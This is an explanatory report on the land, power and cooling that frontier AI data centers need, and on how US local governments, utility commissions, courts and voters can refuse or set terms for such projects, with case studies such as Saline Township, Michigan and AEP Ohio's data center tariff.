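# Which Parts of the AI Supply Chain Citizens and Local Governments Can Reach

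## What does frontier AI need from the physical world, and who controls each part?

Frontier AI development means training and running the most capable AI models. Only a few companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. They do it in data centers, warehouse-like buildings that hold thousands of servers and the electrical and cooling equipment the servers need. Training a model takes weeks or months on specialized chips, and similar chips then run the finished model each time somebody uses it. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute."

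Compute needs land, electricity and cooling. In the United States, a different public body controls each of these, and local governments have begun to use the powers they have. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 restrictions on data centers that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, including 534 in 2026.

### The size of the largest sites

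Utilities and developers measure data centers by the power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, equal to 1,000 MW). Very large data centers, called hyperscale, usually draw tens of megawatts or more, and the biggest AI sites draw far more than that. A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI sites through satellite images and permits.

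The table's power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Where that ranking gives no exact number, the table shows the maximum it implies. Cursor, one of the users at Colossus 2, makes AI coding software.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
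| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW (2028) |

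For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its data center power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures count only IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs. To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others. On those defaults, New Carlisle would need roughly 1.2 GW at peak and Colossus 2 roughly 1.3 GW, so which site is larger depends on whether one counts IT power or total power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

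A data center's owner and user are often different companies. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data center, which Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the one in Abilene, which OpenAI uses. A county board may therefore never deal with the company whose models will run on the site. It may not even deal with the owner, because developers typically propose projects through proxy companies and often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

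### One site, from chip to running model

Oracle would own, and OpenAI would use, a data center planned for Saline Township, a rural community in Michigan. The site had not begun operating by September 2026, so it shows the inputs while people were still deciding about them. The project has sought a tax exemption for property valued at $43 billion, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026). At Epoch AI's typical cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, that would correspond to a site of very roughly 1.4 GW.

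The supply chain for such a site begins far from Michigan. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Chip factories use those machines to make AI processors, and most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan. Three companies supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Other firms assemble the parts into servers and ship them. National governments can interfere with all of this through export licenses and tariffs, but a township cannot. Most of the money also goes to this hardware. Epoch AI attributes $30 billion of a typical $44 billion per gigawatt of server power to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including buildings, electrical equipment, labor and land.

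Townships have a say over land. A developer who wants to build a data center on farmland usually needs a rezoning, which changes the uses that local law allows there. The local terms for the Saline project are in a consent judgment, a court-approved settlement of a lawsuit. They limit the site's future expansion and noise. They also commit the developer to pay $8 million to local fire departments and $4 million to funds for farmland and community investment, provided the tax exemption goes through.

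Electricity is harder to arrange than land. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes three ways to get it. A data center can buy from the local utility, which is the usual choice, sign a contract with a particular power plant that feeds the grid, or use on-site generation, with its own plant at or beside the building. Anyone who wants grid power has to go through interconnection, the process of studying and approving a connection, and has to wait if the study finds that the grid needs new lines or plants first. New grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, which is the main reason developers turn to gas turbines. The Abilene project announced 360 MW of them in January 2025. Michigan's data centers have so far bought their power from the local utility.

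Nearly all the electricity that enters the servers leaves as heat. Some sites remove the heat by evaporating water, and others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop. Evaporation usually uses more water but less electricity, according to a University of Michigan (2026) guide for local officials. The Saline judgment requires a closed loop, and the developer expects to draw about 20,000 gallons a day from its own wells, roughly what four restaurants use. A Google site in Van Buren Township, also in Michigan, plans evaporative cooling and may use more than three million gallons a day.

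Construction needs electricians, heavy equipment and many truck trips. Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from breaking ground to reaching 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Data centers also get public support through tax breaks. In December 2024 Michigan exempted large data centers from state sales and use taxes, and the Citizens Research Council credits that law with prompting the state's boom in hyperscale proposals. The Saline developer also wants a local property-tax exemption.

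Customers are the last link in the supply chain. OpenAI will rent the finished capacity and pay for it with money from investors and from the subscribers, businesses and governments that buy access to its models. A state university or city that buys AI services is therefore part of the same chain that runs through Saline Township.

### Who decides what in the United States

No single permit covers a data center. One building can involve every level of government, so it is easy to mistake which level is responsible for what.

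- Towns, cities and counties decide how people may use land. They write zoning rules, hear rezoning requests and regulate noise, which in Michigan no state or federal law covers. They can also adopt a moratorium, a time-limited halt on accepting or approving applications.
- State legislatures write the laws under which towns and counties act, and they grant most of the large tax exemptions. They can also take local power away, which lawyers call preemption. A West Virginia law, for example, forbids counties and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. State agencies approve power plants and issue many air and water permits under authority that federal law delegates to them. Some federal environmental laws also allow a citizen suit, a lawsuit in which private parties enforce the law themselves.
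- The utility commission, a state body, approves the electricity rates that customers pay and many of the investments that utilities make. It can approve a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very big customers, such as minimum payments and long contracts. Utilities that a city owns generally answer to the city instead.
- Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market across much of the country. The largest, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Northwest, Southwest and Southeast have no such operator.
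- The federal government regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Other federal agencies license nuclear plants, control federal land and decide which chips may leave the country.

Federal involvement is growing but does not extend to choosing sites. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting very large customers, but left power plant siting and retail rates to the states. States also still control the siting and construction of the large customer's own project, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) likewise places individual data centers mostly under state and local siting authority, with federal permits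 needed for particular features such as a nuclear reactor or an interstate gas pipeline.

Congress could change this. Legis1's summary of a September 2026 report by the same research service lists the power over interstate commerce as one way Congress could regulate where and how companies build data centers, and a broad preemption clause as a way to remove state and local limits. No court has yet ruled on whether the commerce power covers data centers.

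The scheme also has local exceptions. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, supplies the Memphis area, and Tennessee's utility commission does not set its rates. On November 29, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that a new TVA connection would add almost 1 GW at Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Memphis residents who object to the connection must go to a federal body, while Saline Township residents can go to the Michigan Public Service Commission.

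In some countries, a national agency decides where data centers can go before local governments are involved. China's central planners have designated some regions as national computing hubs and steer large projects toward them. Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and later began awarding limited capacity to applicants it selected. Under such systems, local governments have much less power to refuse a project, and objectors have to persuade the national agency.

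### Three tests for a point of control

A chokepoint is an input that a project cannot do without and that few parties control. Advanced chips fit that description best of the inputs listed, but they give a county board no leverage. Residents need inputs that are reachable, meaning open to a lawful decision or challenge by residents, civil-society groups, or local or state governments. The lawful actions this report covers are votes, hearings, permits, lawsuits, contracts and public purchasing. Three questions help to judge how much leverage a given input offers.

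1. Who has the legal power to refuse? Many bodies can comment on a project or attach conditions to it without being able to stop it.
2. Can the company get the same thing elsewhere? If it can, a refusal may lead only to relocation, the rebuilding elsewhere of a project refused in one place.
3. Does the decision come before the company is committed? Once a developer holds permits it may also hold vested rights, which protect a project already permitted or under way when the rules change.

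A Michigan township can refuse to rezone land, but state law forbids zoning that totally excludes a land use for which someone has shown a need. The Citizens Research Council points out that no court has decided whether a hyperscale developer could show such a need, so a flat refusal risks litigation. Michigan courts have upheld short moratoria adopted in good faith.

The answer to the second question weakens the township's position. Data travels so fast that a building hundreds of miles away can serve the same users, and much of the country has flat land for sale. Land that already has a large power connection nearby is scarcer, which is one reason to treat land and electricity separately. A moratorium in Howell Township did deter a developer, but a developer that leaves one township may still build in another. Miklian notes that the threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want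 the investment, but much less on residents who want the project gone.

In Miklian's data on 2,191 projects, restrictions that a county adopted within six months of a project's announcement were the most likely to halt construction. This is a correlation, and counties that act quickly may differ in other ways, such as how well residents organize or how solid the project was to begin with. Before announcing a project, companies often choose sites, take options on land and negotiate over infrastructure in confidence, so a developer may have spent heavily by the time the public hears anything. By these tests, land gives a Michigan township some power over what is built there, strongest early on, but little power over whether the company finds its compute elsewhere.

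How to judge such a result depends on what people wanted. Miklian distinguishes opponents who want to keep a data center out entirely from those who want time to examine the proposal and those who want better terms. One document can combine these demands. The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, covers statewide moratoria as well as protections for electricity customers and limits on subsidies.

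Supporters mainly want the investment, and many federal officials see slow grid construction as a threat to American competitiveness in AI. Local supporters point to revenue. Van Buren Township estimates that the Google site will bring an average of $9.3 million a year to all its taxing jurisdictions over the first 12 years. Some supporters want better terms too, and they have more bargaining power than people who would refuse whatever the terms, because they can offer their support in exchange.

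A moratorium can therefore satisfy a group that wanted more time but fail its allies who wanted to keep the developer out, since they gain nothing lasting unless the developer walks away. Developers do not always walk away. Google's proposed data center in Luxembourg stayed suspended for years while the company kept its options on the site.

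## How can a town or county refuse a data center?

In the United States, towns and counties refuse data centers mainly through their power over land use. They can decline to rezone a site, deny a special permit, reject a plan that breaks local rules, or adopt limits before any developer applies. Refusing gets harder as a project advances, and a court may still overturn a refusal that passed easily at a public meeting.

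### From land option to building permit

Developers usually start by securing options to buy land later at an agreed price and by talking privately with officials and the local utility. Nobody votes at this stage, so residents have nothing formal to oppose even if they hear about the project. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a resident, says the town learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*). Applied Digital says it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires.

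Whether people hear about a project in time depends partly on the local press. In Miklian's data, journalists had covered a project by the month it entered the records in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets, but in only 40% of those with one, two or none. Reporters in 15 counties told readers when officials would next meet, vote or hold a hearing, a median of 12 days ahead.

The first public decision is usually a rezoning. A zoning ordinance divides a community into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Farm districts rarely allow data centers. A planning commission, usually made up of appointed residents, holds a hearing on the requested change and recommends whether to approve it, and then the elected board votes. Courts in most states treat a rezoning as a kind of lawmaking and give the board wide discretion, so this is the best time to refuse.

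Some ordinances allow data centers in a district only with a special permit, also called a conditional-use permit. The board then has less freedom to refuse, because it must judge the application by standards already in the ordinance, such as traffic, noise and effects on neighbors. A developer who meets those standards has a strong claim to approval.

The site plan comes next and shows where the buildings, roads, drainage and power equipment will go. Michigan law requires officials to approve a plan that complies with the ordinance, so a commission that wants to refuse must identify where the plan doesn't comply. The planning commission in Allen Park, near Detroit, denied a plan for a 26 MW data center on June 4, 2026, after postponing the vote three times (Cunningham, 2026, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*). That October, Van Buren Township officials approved Google's plans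 despite months of opposition (Molina, 2026, *Van Buren Township officials approve plans for controversial Google data center campus*). The building permit comes last. Staff check the drawings against construction codes, normally without a hearing.

Some projects never come before an elected board. If the zoning already permits the use, the developer can go straight to the site plan. Planners call this building "by right." Older industrial districts can allow it when their rules permit warehouses or data processing in general terms. Some rural land has no zoning at all. In November 2026 voters in Adams County, Ohio, approved two measures that created zoning in unincorporated areas, so a data center there will now need suitably zoned land.

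A township may also lack authority over the builder. Michigan's state universities, for example, are largely exempt from local zoning. Officials in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, have vowed to fight a computing center that the University of Michigan plans with Los Alamos, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory. They made the vow after the university's regents approved the construction costs (Allnutt, 2026, *‘We don't want your community benefits’*).

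A town can also act too late, because even a ban does not apply to a project that already has vested rights. States differ on when those rights begin. Michigan courts generally look for a building permit and substantial construction, while in Washington State a complete permit application is enough. Before those rights begin, a council can usually change the rules even if the developer has already spent money, though that spending gives the developer a reason to sue.

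### Moratoria, size caps and distances

Councils usually adopt a moratorium to gain time to write permanent rules. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a campaigning guide, recommends at least 180 days so residents have time to take part.

In Birmingham, Alabama, residents and environmental advocates pressed officials to act, complaining that data center projects offered the city little in return for their noise and heavy demands on utilities. After a public hearing on March 3, 2026, the council voted unanimously to pause new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more for 180 days, until the end of August. Two projects already in permitting could continue under the old rules: an expansion by DC Blox, a data center company, and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, a cloud company. The vote gave residents time to press for a say over later projects but, as Miklian points out, did not help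 anyone who wanted to stop those two.

Exempting pending projects probably lowers the legal risk. Independence, Missouri, also exempted a Nebius project that was already under review. In Gibraltar, Michigan, the developers of a 100 MW proposal for a former steel site sued the city over its moratorium (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). In federal court, they claim that the city unlawfully halted their existing application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*).

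Miklian's data cover projects whose counties adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Of the 71 projects with opposition recorded before the restriction, 17 had started construction by October 2026, compared with only one of the 39 without. The exemptions may explain this odd result. Miklian suggests that a filed application gives residents something concrete to organize against but also exempts the project from a pause on new applications. The evidence is thin because developers had announced most of these projects in 2026, so few had had time to start, and because in ten of the 24 cancellations the developer withdrew before the county acted.

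A council avoids the problem if it acts before anyone applies. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Boise, Idaho, had no applications for what its mayor calls "mega data centers" when the council approved a moratorium on them in November 2026. It also describes less decisive councils. Memphis rejected an 18-month pause on a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing pause to June 2027.

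A local government can follow a temporary moratorium with a permanent limit. Groton, Connecticut, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned any above 12,500 square feet, roughly the size of a chain drugstore. Voters in the Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury instead set the limit by electricity use, banning data centers of more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The largest AI sites draw more than thirty times that much power, so a 25 MW cap prevents frontier development but still allows an ordinary server building.

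Location rules and operating limits are milder than a total ban. Atlanta bans data centers in one zoning district, around its Beltline trail. A setback is the minimum distance between a building and a property line or the nearest home, and a long enough one leaves no room to build on a small parcel. A noise limit rarely stops a project, but it can force a developer to buy quieter fans or put up sound walls. These rules are legally safer than a total ban in states that forbid towns to exclude a land use completely.

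### Saline Township: a refusal that lasted five weeks

On September 10, 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the data center that OpenAI is to use. The township treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the project conflicted with the township's master plan, its long-term guide to land use, and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it. Two days later the landowners and a company affiliated with the developer, Related Digital, sued.

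They alleged exclusionary zoning. Laws against it arose in the early 1900s to stop towns from using zoning to keep out poorer and minority residents, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. Michigan's law is broader, protecting any legal and financially workable use from a total ban if the community has land for it and somebody can show a "demonstrated need" (Michigan Public, 2026).

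Saline Township was in a weak position to deny that its zoning totally banned data centers. Its I-1 industrial zoning category could have allowed one, but no land was zoned I-1, and its future land use map showed none either. Related Digital's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing."

The other question was whose need counts. Zink argued that the demand for data centers was regional and not tied to this township. David Landry, a lawyer who advised the township, told residents that the test also covers the surrounding area, which could mean all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. The developer also cited the high-voltage lines that already crossed the property and had enough unused capacity for the project. The complaint described this as probably the site's "most important and unique" feature, according to Planet Detroit (2025), a local news outlet.

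No judge weighed these arguments, because the township settled. The plaintiffs' lawyer had warned that they might add a claim for damages, and the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, mentioned a northern Michigan township that a court had recently ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. Such an outcome is "rare," he said, "but it's not impossible." The board of Saline Township, which has 2,277 people, voted 4–1 to settle, with the supervisor, James Marion, voting against. The parties filed the consent judgment on October 15.

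The agreement confines construction to 250 acres, limits noise to 55 decibels, a little quieter than ordinary conversation, and protects 47.5 acres of wetland with a conservation easement. The developer must restore the land if the data center closes, and may never sell the site to a tax-exempt body. Michigan Public reports one-time payments of $10 million, while Inside Climate News reports $14 million, plus annual contributions of at least $1.6 million to the township and $8 million to local schools.

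People in the township disagreed about the settlement. Lucas told Planet Detroit (2025) that it was "the lesser of two evils" and that losing in court would have meant losing these protections. He also thought having one industrial site would help the township defend itself against the next claim of exclusion. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the board should have refused to settle or asked for far more, since the sum was "probably a joke" to the developer. The threat of damages was enough to frighten a small township, but neither man can show he was right because the legal theory behind it is still untested for hyperscale data centers.

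In January 2026 the board rezoned the land and then reversed itself because, as Landry explained, a court cannot order a town to zone in a particular way. The project continued under the consent judgment anyway, and the reversal took away the ordinance that residents who still opposed the project had hoped to put to a referendum, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported. At a court hearing on the settlement, the developer's side cited a nonrefundable $40 million deposit to the utility DTE Energy and $2 billion of specialized equipment on order, according to Planet Detroit. Leaders broke ground in June 2026.

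Lucas noted that other communities may have more room to push back, because Saline Township's trouble came largely from having no industrial land. If a Michigan township has zoned one suitable area for data centers, under conditions it sets, it can more easily defend against a claim of total exclusion when it refuses one elsewhere.

### Residents who sue over an approval

Opponents can also sue when a board approves a data center. In December 2023 the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, near Washington, rezoned more than 2,000 acres beside the Manassas battlefield for a data center complex called the Digital Gateway. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a circuit court judge voided the rezonings because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. The developers appealed. A county that loses on procedural grounds like these can in principle advertise correctly, hold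 the hearing again and reach the same decision, though by then the board's membership or public opinion may have changed.

It is harder to persuade a judge that a board weighed the merits badly. In Sangamon County, Illinois, residents challenged the county board's April 2026 approval of zoning for a hyperscale data center. The county's lawyers argued that the county may "value economic development more than the potential for a little bit of pollution" (Raju, 2026, *Judge weighs data center lawsuit’s future*). The judge dismissed the suit on November 6 (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*). Judges' deference to elected boards protects refusals as well as approvals.

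### Who comes to hearings, and what officials face

The people who speak at hearings are not a cross-section of the community. Miklian reviews research finding that homeowners with spare time and a property interest have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions, and that residents who speak about data centers tend to be less supportive than their officials. Hearings can therefore leave out the people with the most at stake. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that Black environmental organizers believe developers favor marginalized neighborhoods, where residents have long asked for a real say over what gets built near them.

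Supporters answer that objectors are interfering with other people's property and depriving the whole community of revenue. In Saline Township, landowners who wanted to sell sued alongside the developer, Related Digital, which said the refusal denied them a reasonable choice about their own land. Its chief executive told the board that the project would quadruple the township's tax revenue. Applied Digital credits its project in Harwood with jobs and wider economic benefits.

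Some officials say they have little choice over data centers, and both sides blame them. *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) reports that a dispute in Marshall, Michigan, led to "credible" death threats against the city council. At least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities faced recall efforts, most of which failed because of problems with signatures or petition wording. Elaine Ferris, who had served 18 years on Mason's city council, appeared to be the only one whose recall would reach the November ballot. She says the vote that angered people was meant to protect Mason by putting rules in place before a developer came.

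### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

Residents can also vote on the projects. In a referendum, they collect signatures to force a public vote on an ordinance the council has already passed. In an initiative, they write the measure themselves. According to Mahoney, more than half of the data center measures that November began as citizen initiatives. Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centers, helped draft the measures in many Ohio communities (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*).

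Getting a measure onto the ballot is often the hard part. *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, from the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, describes several cases. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence ruled that the city's tax incentives for the Nebius project were not open to a referendum. Mason's council repealed its data center ordinance rather than send it to voters, and the mayor said the council could pass it again at the next meeting. But in Wilmington, Ohio, where opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of four parcels for a $6 billion project, they filed 1,529, and voters rejected all four rezonings.

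By every count, the restrictive side won nearly all the data center ballot questions on November 3, though the totals differ. Miklian counts 42 questions, all decided for the restrictive side, with support ranging from 60.1% to 88.3% and a median of 77.2%. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's count of 40 out of 41.

| Kind of question | Miklian | Bonatesta |
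|---|---|---|
| Binding limits, approved | 26 | 25 |
| Binding permissions or project terms, rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory support for limits, approved | 3 | 2 |
| Advisory support for data centers, rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Binding review rule, rejected (Harwood) | not counted | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 41 |

Harwood is the one exception. Its measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. Voters defeated it 325 to 105. Miklian counted only questions specific to data centers, which is probably why Harwood is missing from that list. The measure would not have affected Applied Digital's existing project, and the mayor objected that it would burden other businesses and cost too much for a small city (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Several headlines overstated the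 result by calling it a vote for data centers. Redbud Consulting, the polling firm behind the tracker *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), gave the press a third total, 45, again with Harwood as the only exception.

About three quarters of the votes were binding. These included outright bans, caps, six-month pauses in Maine, and a rule in Grove City, Ohio, that voters must approve any development using more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the permitted uses of one tract. The nine or ten advisory votes, mostly in Illinois, show a county board what its voters think, but the board may still approve the project.

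Voters in both Republican and Democratic towns favored restrictions by wide margins. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, 79.7% voted for the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did. Most of the votes were held in places where opponents had already organized, so the median cannot represent the whole country. Polls also show little support for data centers, however. Whalen cites one in which only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their community.

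Voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 data center measures decided in 2026 through mid-November, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Six of the measures were decided before November, including one on tax districts. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day pause that would apply to data centers as small as 2,500 square feet. On December 15, voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide whether to prohibit data centers of 25 MW or more. That measure was proposed in response to a project by the developer Stark Power that still has to go through the city's planning process, so a ban would come before any approval.

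## Can the public control whether a data center gets grid power?

Towns and counties usually have no say over whether a utility serves a data center. In most of the United States, a utility must serve any customer in its territory who accepts its terms, so the public can mainly influence those terms, which the state utility commission usually approves. They cover how much the customer pays, how long it commits, and who covers the cost if it leaves.

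### From request to connection

AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state, had so many data centers asking for power that it needed a formal procedure. Its *Data Center Tariff* sets out the steps for new data centers of 25 MW or more. The utility's territory includes New Albany, where Meta is building an AI campus called Prometheus.

1. **Request.** The developer must own, lease or hold an option on the land. It gives AEP Ohio a location, the power it finally wants and a schedule for reaching that level, called the load ramp.
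2. **Study.** The developer pays $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size, within 45 days or loses its place. Engineers then work out what new equipment the grid needs. AEP Ohio aims to finish in 45 days, or 60 if the regional network needs upgrades.
3. **Contract.** The developer has 60 days to sign two documents. One commits it to repay the full construction cost if it cancels or delays by more than a year. The other fixes its capacity and payments.
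4. **Upgrades.** AEP Ohio adds the signed demand to the forecast it sends to PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, which plans the regional lines. Service starts when the equipment is in place.

Other utilities vary the details. Residents have no vote at any of these steps, and often no way to learn that a request exists.

A customer generally pays for equipment that only it uses, such as a substation at its site. Utilities usually spread the cost of lines that strengthen the wider network across all their customers.

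### How a shared upgrade reaches household bills

Suppose a utility's customers need 9,500 MW at the busiest hour of the year, which is within AEP Ohio's recent range, and together pay $1,000 million a year for transmission. A developer signs up for 500 MW, and the utility spends $400 million on new lines to serve it. Utilities recover the cost of new lines over decades, with interest and profit, so at 12% a year these lines add $48 million to the annual total. If customers split that total according to demand, each customer's share depends on how much power the data center pays for. All the figures except the peak are invented.

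| Demand the data center pays for | It pays per year | Everyone else pays | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW, as contracted | $52.4 million | $995.6 million | –$4.4 million |
| 425 MW (85%) | $44.9 million | $1,003.1 million | +$3.1 million |
| 300 MW (60%) | $32.1 million | $1,015.9 million | +$15.9 million |
| None: it never opens | $0 | $1,048 million | +$48 million |

The top row shows the case data center companies make, that a large customer that arrives and stays also helps pay for the old lines, which can lower other bills. The bottom row shows what consumer advocates fear. If 1.3 million households account for 40% of the remaining demand, a data center that never opens costs each of them about $15 a year, which they might not notice for one project but would for twenty.

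In practice, PJM spreads half the cost of its largest lines across its whole region, so a family in New Jersey can help pay for a line that serves data centers in Virginia. Switching to another electricity supplier may not let customers avoid transmission charges. In 2025 the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the state commission's refusal to let customers who switch avoid AEP Ohio's transmission charge, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Rejects Challenge to AEP Ohio Electric Service Plan* (2025).

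Data centers can also raise bills before they are built. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years, and it uses demand forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy. The main auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed roughly $9.3 billion of the second auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centers, both existing and forecast. A forecast that includes many projects nobody will build therefore raises household bills.

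### How outsiders get into a commission case

A utility commission decides cases much as a court does. The utility files a request, the parties submit written testimony and question each other's witnesses, and the commissioners must base their decision on that evidence. Anyone can send a comment or speak at a public hearing, but a comment usually counts for less than sworn testimony. A group that wants to present evidence, question the utility or appeal generally has to intervene, which means becoming a party by showing that the case affects it.

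In Indiana, the utility Indiana Michigan Power asked the state commission on July 30, 2025, to approve a special contract with Google. Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, a consumer group, petitioned to intervene two days later, and the commission admitted it on August 11, according to an order of the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). Paying lawyers and expert witnesses for the following months is harder than joining the case, which is why many states fund a public advocate for consumers.

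The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, helped decide the AEP Ohio case. The utility applied for special data center terms in May 2024, and that October two rival groups each filed a proposed settlement. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' energy group backed the first. AEP Ohio, the staff of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), the Consumers' Counsel, Walmart and Ohio Partners for Affordable Energy backed the second, which PUCO adopted on July 9, 2025, after hearings that winter (PUCO, 2025). Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the tech companies' version would have moved more of the cost onto residential bills. Utility Dive reported that the Data Center Coalition objected that AEP Ohio was singling out one industry and that no other American utility imposed such terms.

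The losing parties asked the commission to reconsider, and it refused. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association then appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. Manufacturers, who also use a lot of electricity, fear that a utility allowed to single out data centers could single them out next. The association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) calls the decision unfair discrimination. The Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the decision on March 24, 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The tariff stayed in force during the appeal.

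A commission can also decide without a contested hearing. Michigan law allows this when a change will not raise other customers' rates. In December 2025 the state's commission approved the utility DTE's contracts for the Saline Township data center this way, over the objections of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel. The contracts run for at least 19 years and require the customer to pay for at least 80% of its capacity. Those may well be good terms, but outsiders had no chance to cross-examine DTE about them.

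### What AEP Ohio's tariff requires

Under AEP Ohio's old terms, a large customer had to pay for at least 60% of the capacity it had reserved, according to a filing with PJM by AEP, the utility's parent company. (Vorys, a law firm, gives 65%.) AEP Ohio asked to raise that minimum to 90% for data centers, and the settlement set it at no more than 85%.

The Consumers' Counsel describes the rule as at least 85%, but the tariff sets a lower minimum for smaller sites. A site with 25 to 75 MW of contracted capacity must pay for at least 15 MW plus 85% of whatever exceeds 25 MW. That is 36.25 MW for a 50 MW site, or about 73%. The share rises with size until it reaches 85% at roughly 117 MW. A 1 GW site would pay for at least 850 MW every month, even if half its servers were never installed. If a site's actual use has been high, its minimum can instead be 85% of its highest monthly peak in the past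 11 months.

The contract covers a load ramp of up to four years and the eight years after it. The required capacity starts at 50% in the first year and rises to 90% in the fourth. A customer can leave early only after five years at full contract, and it must pay three more years of minimum charges.

It must also post collateral equal to half the total minimum charges over the contract, unless it has both a strong credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Google or Microsoft can probably meet that test, but a small developer with an option on some land and no tenant yet probably cannot. The tariff is therefore hardest on companies far removed from frontier AI development, although frontier companies may rent from them.

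AEP Ohio exempted data centers that already had service or a contract, so the rules came too late for much of the demand. The commission has since tightened them. In April 2026 it added a minimum monthly charge for new data centers. In the same rate case, it granted AEP Ohio $11 million of the $97 million the utility wanted (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026). In August it addressed the risk that data centers without their own supplier would fall back on the default service that many households use. AEP Ohio must now buy power for those data centers separately and charge them the full cost, The VW Independent reported.

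Regulators in other states approved comparable terms during 2025. Dominion's take effect in January 2027.

| Utility and state | Applies from | Minimum payment | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, Ohio | 25 MW | up to 85% of capacity | 8 years after a ramp of up to 4 |
| Indiana Michigan Power, Indiana | 70 MW at one site | 80% | 12 years after a ramp of up to 5 |
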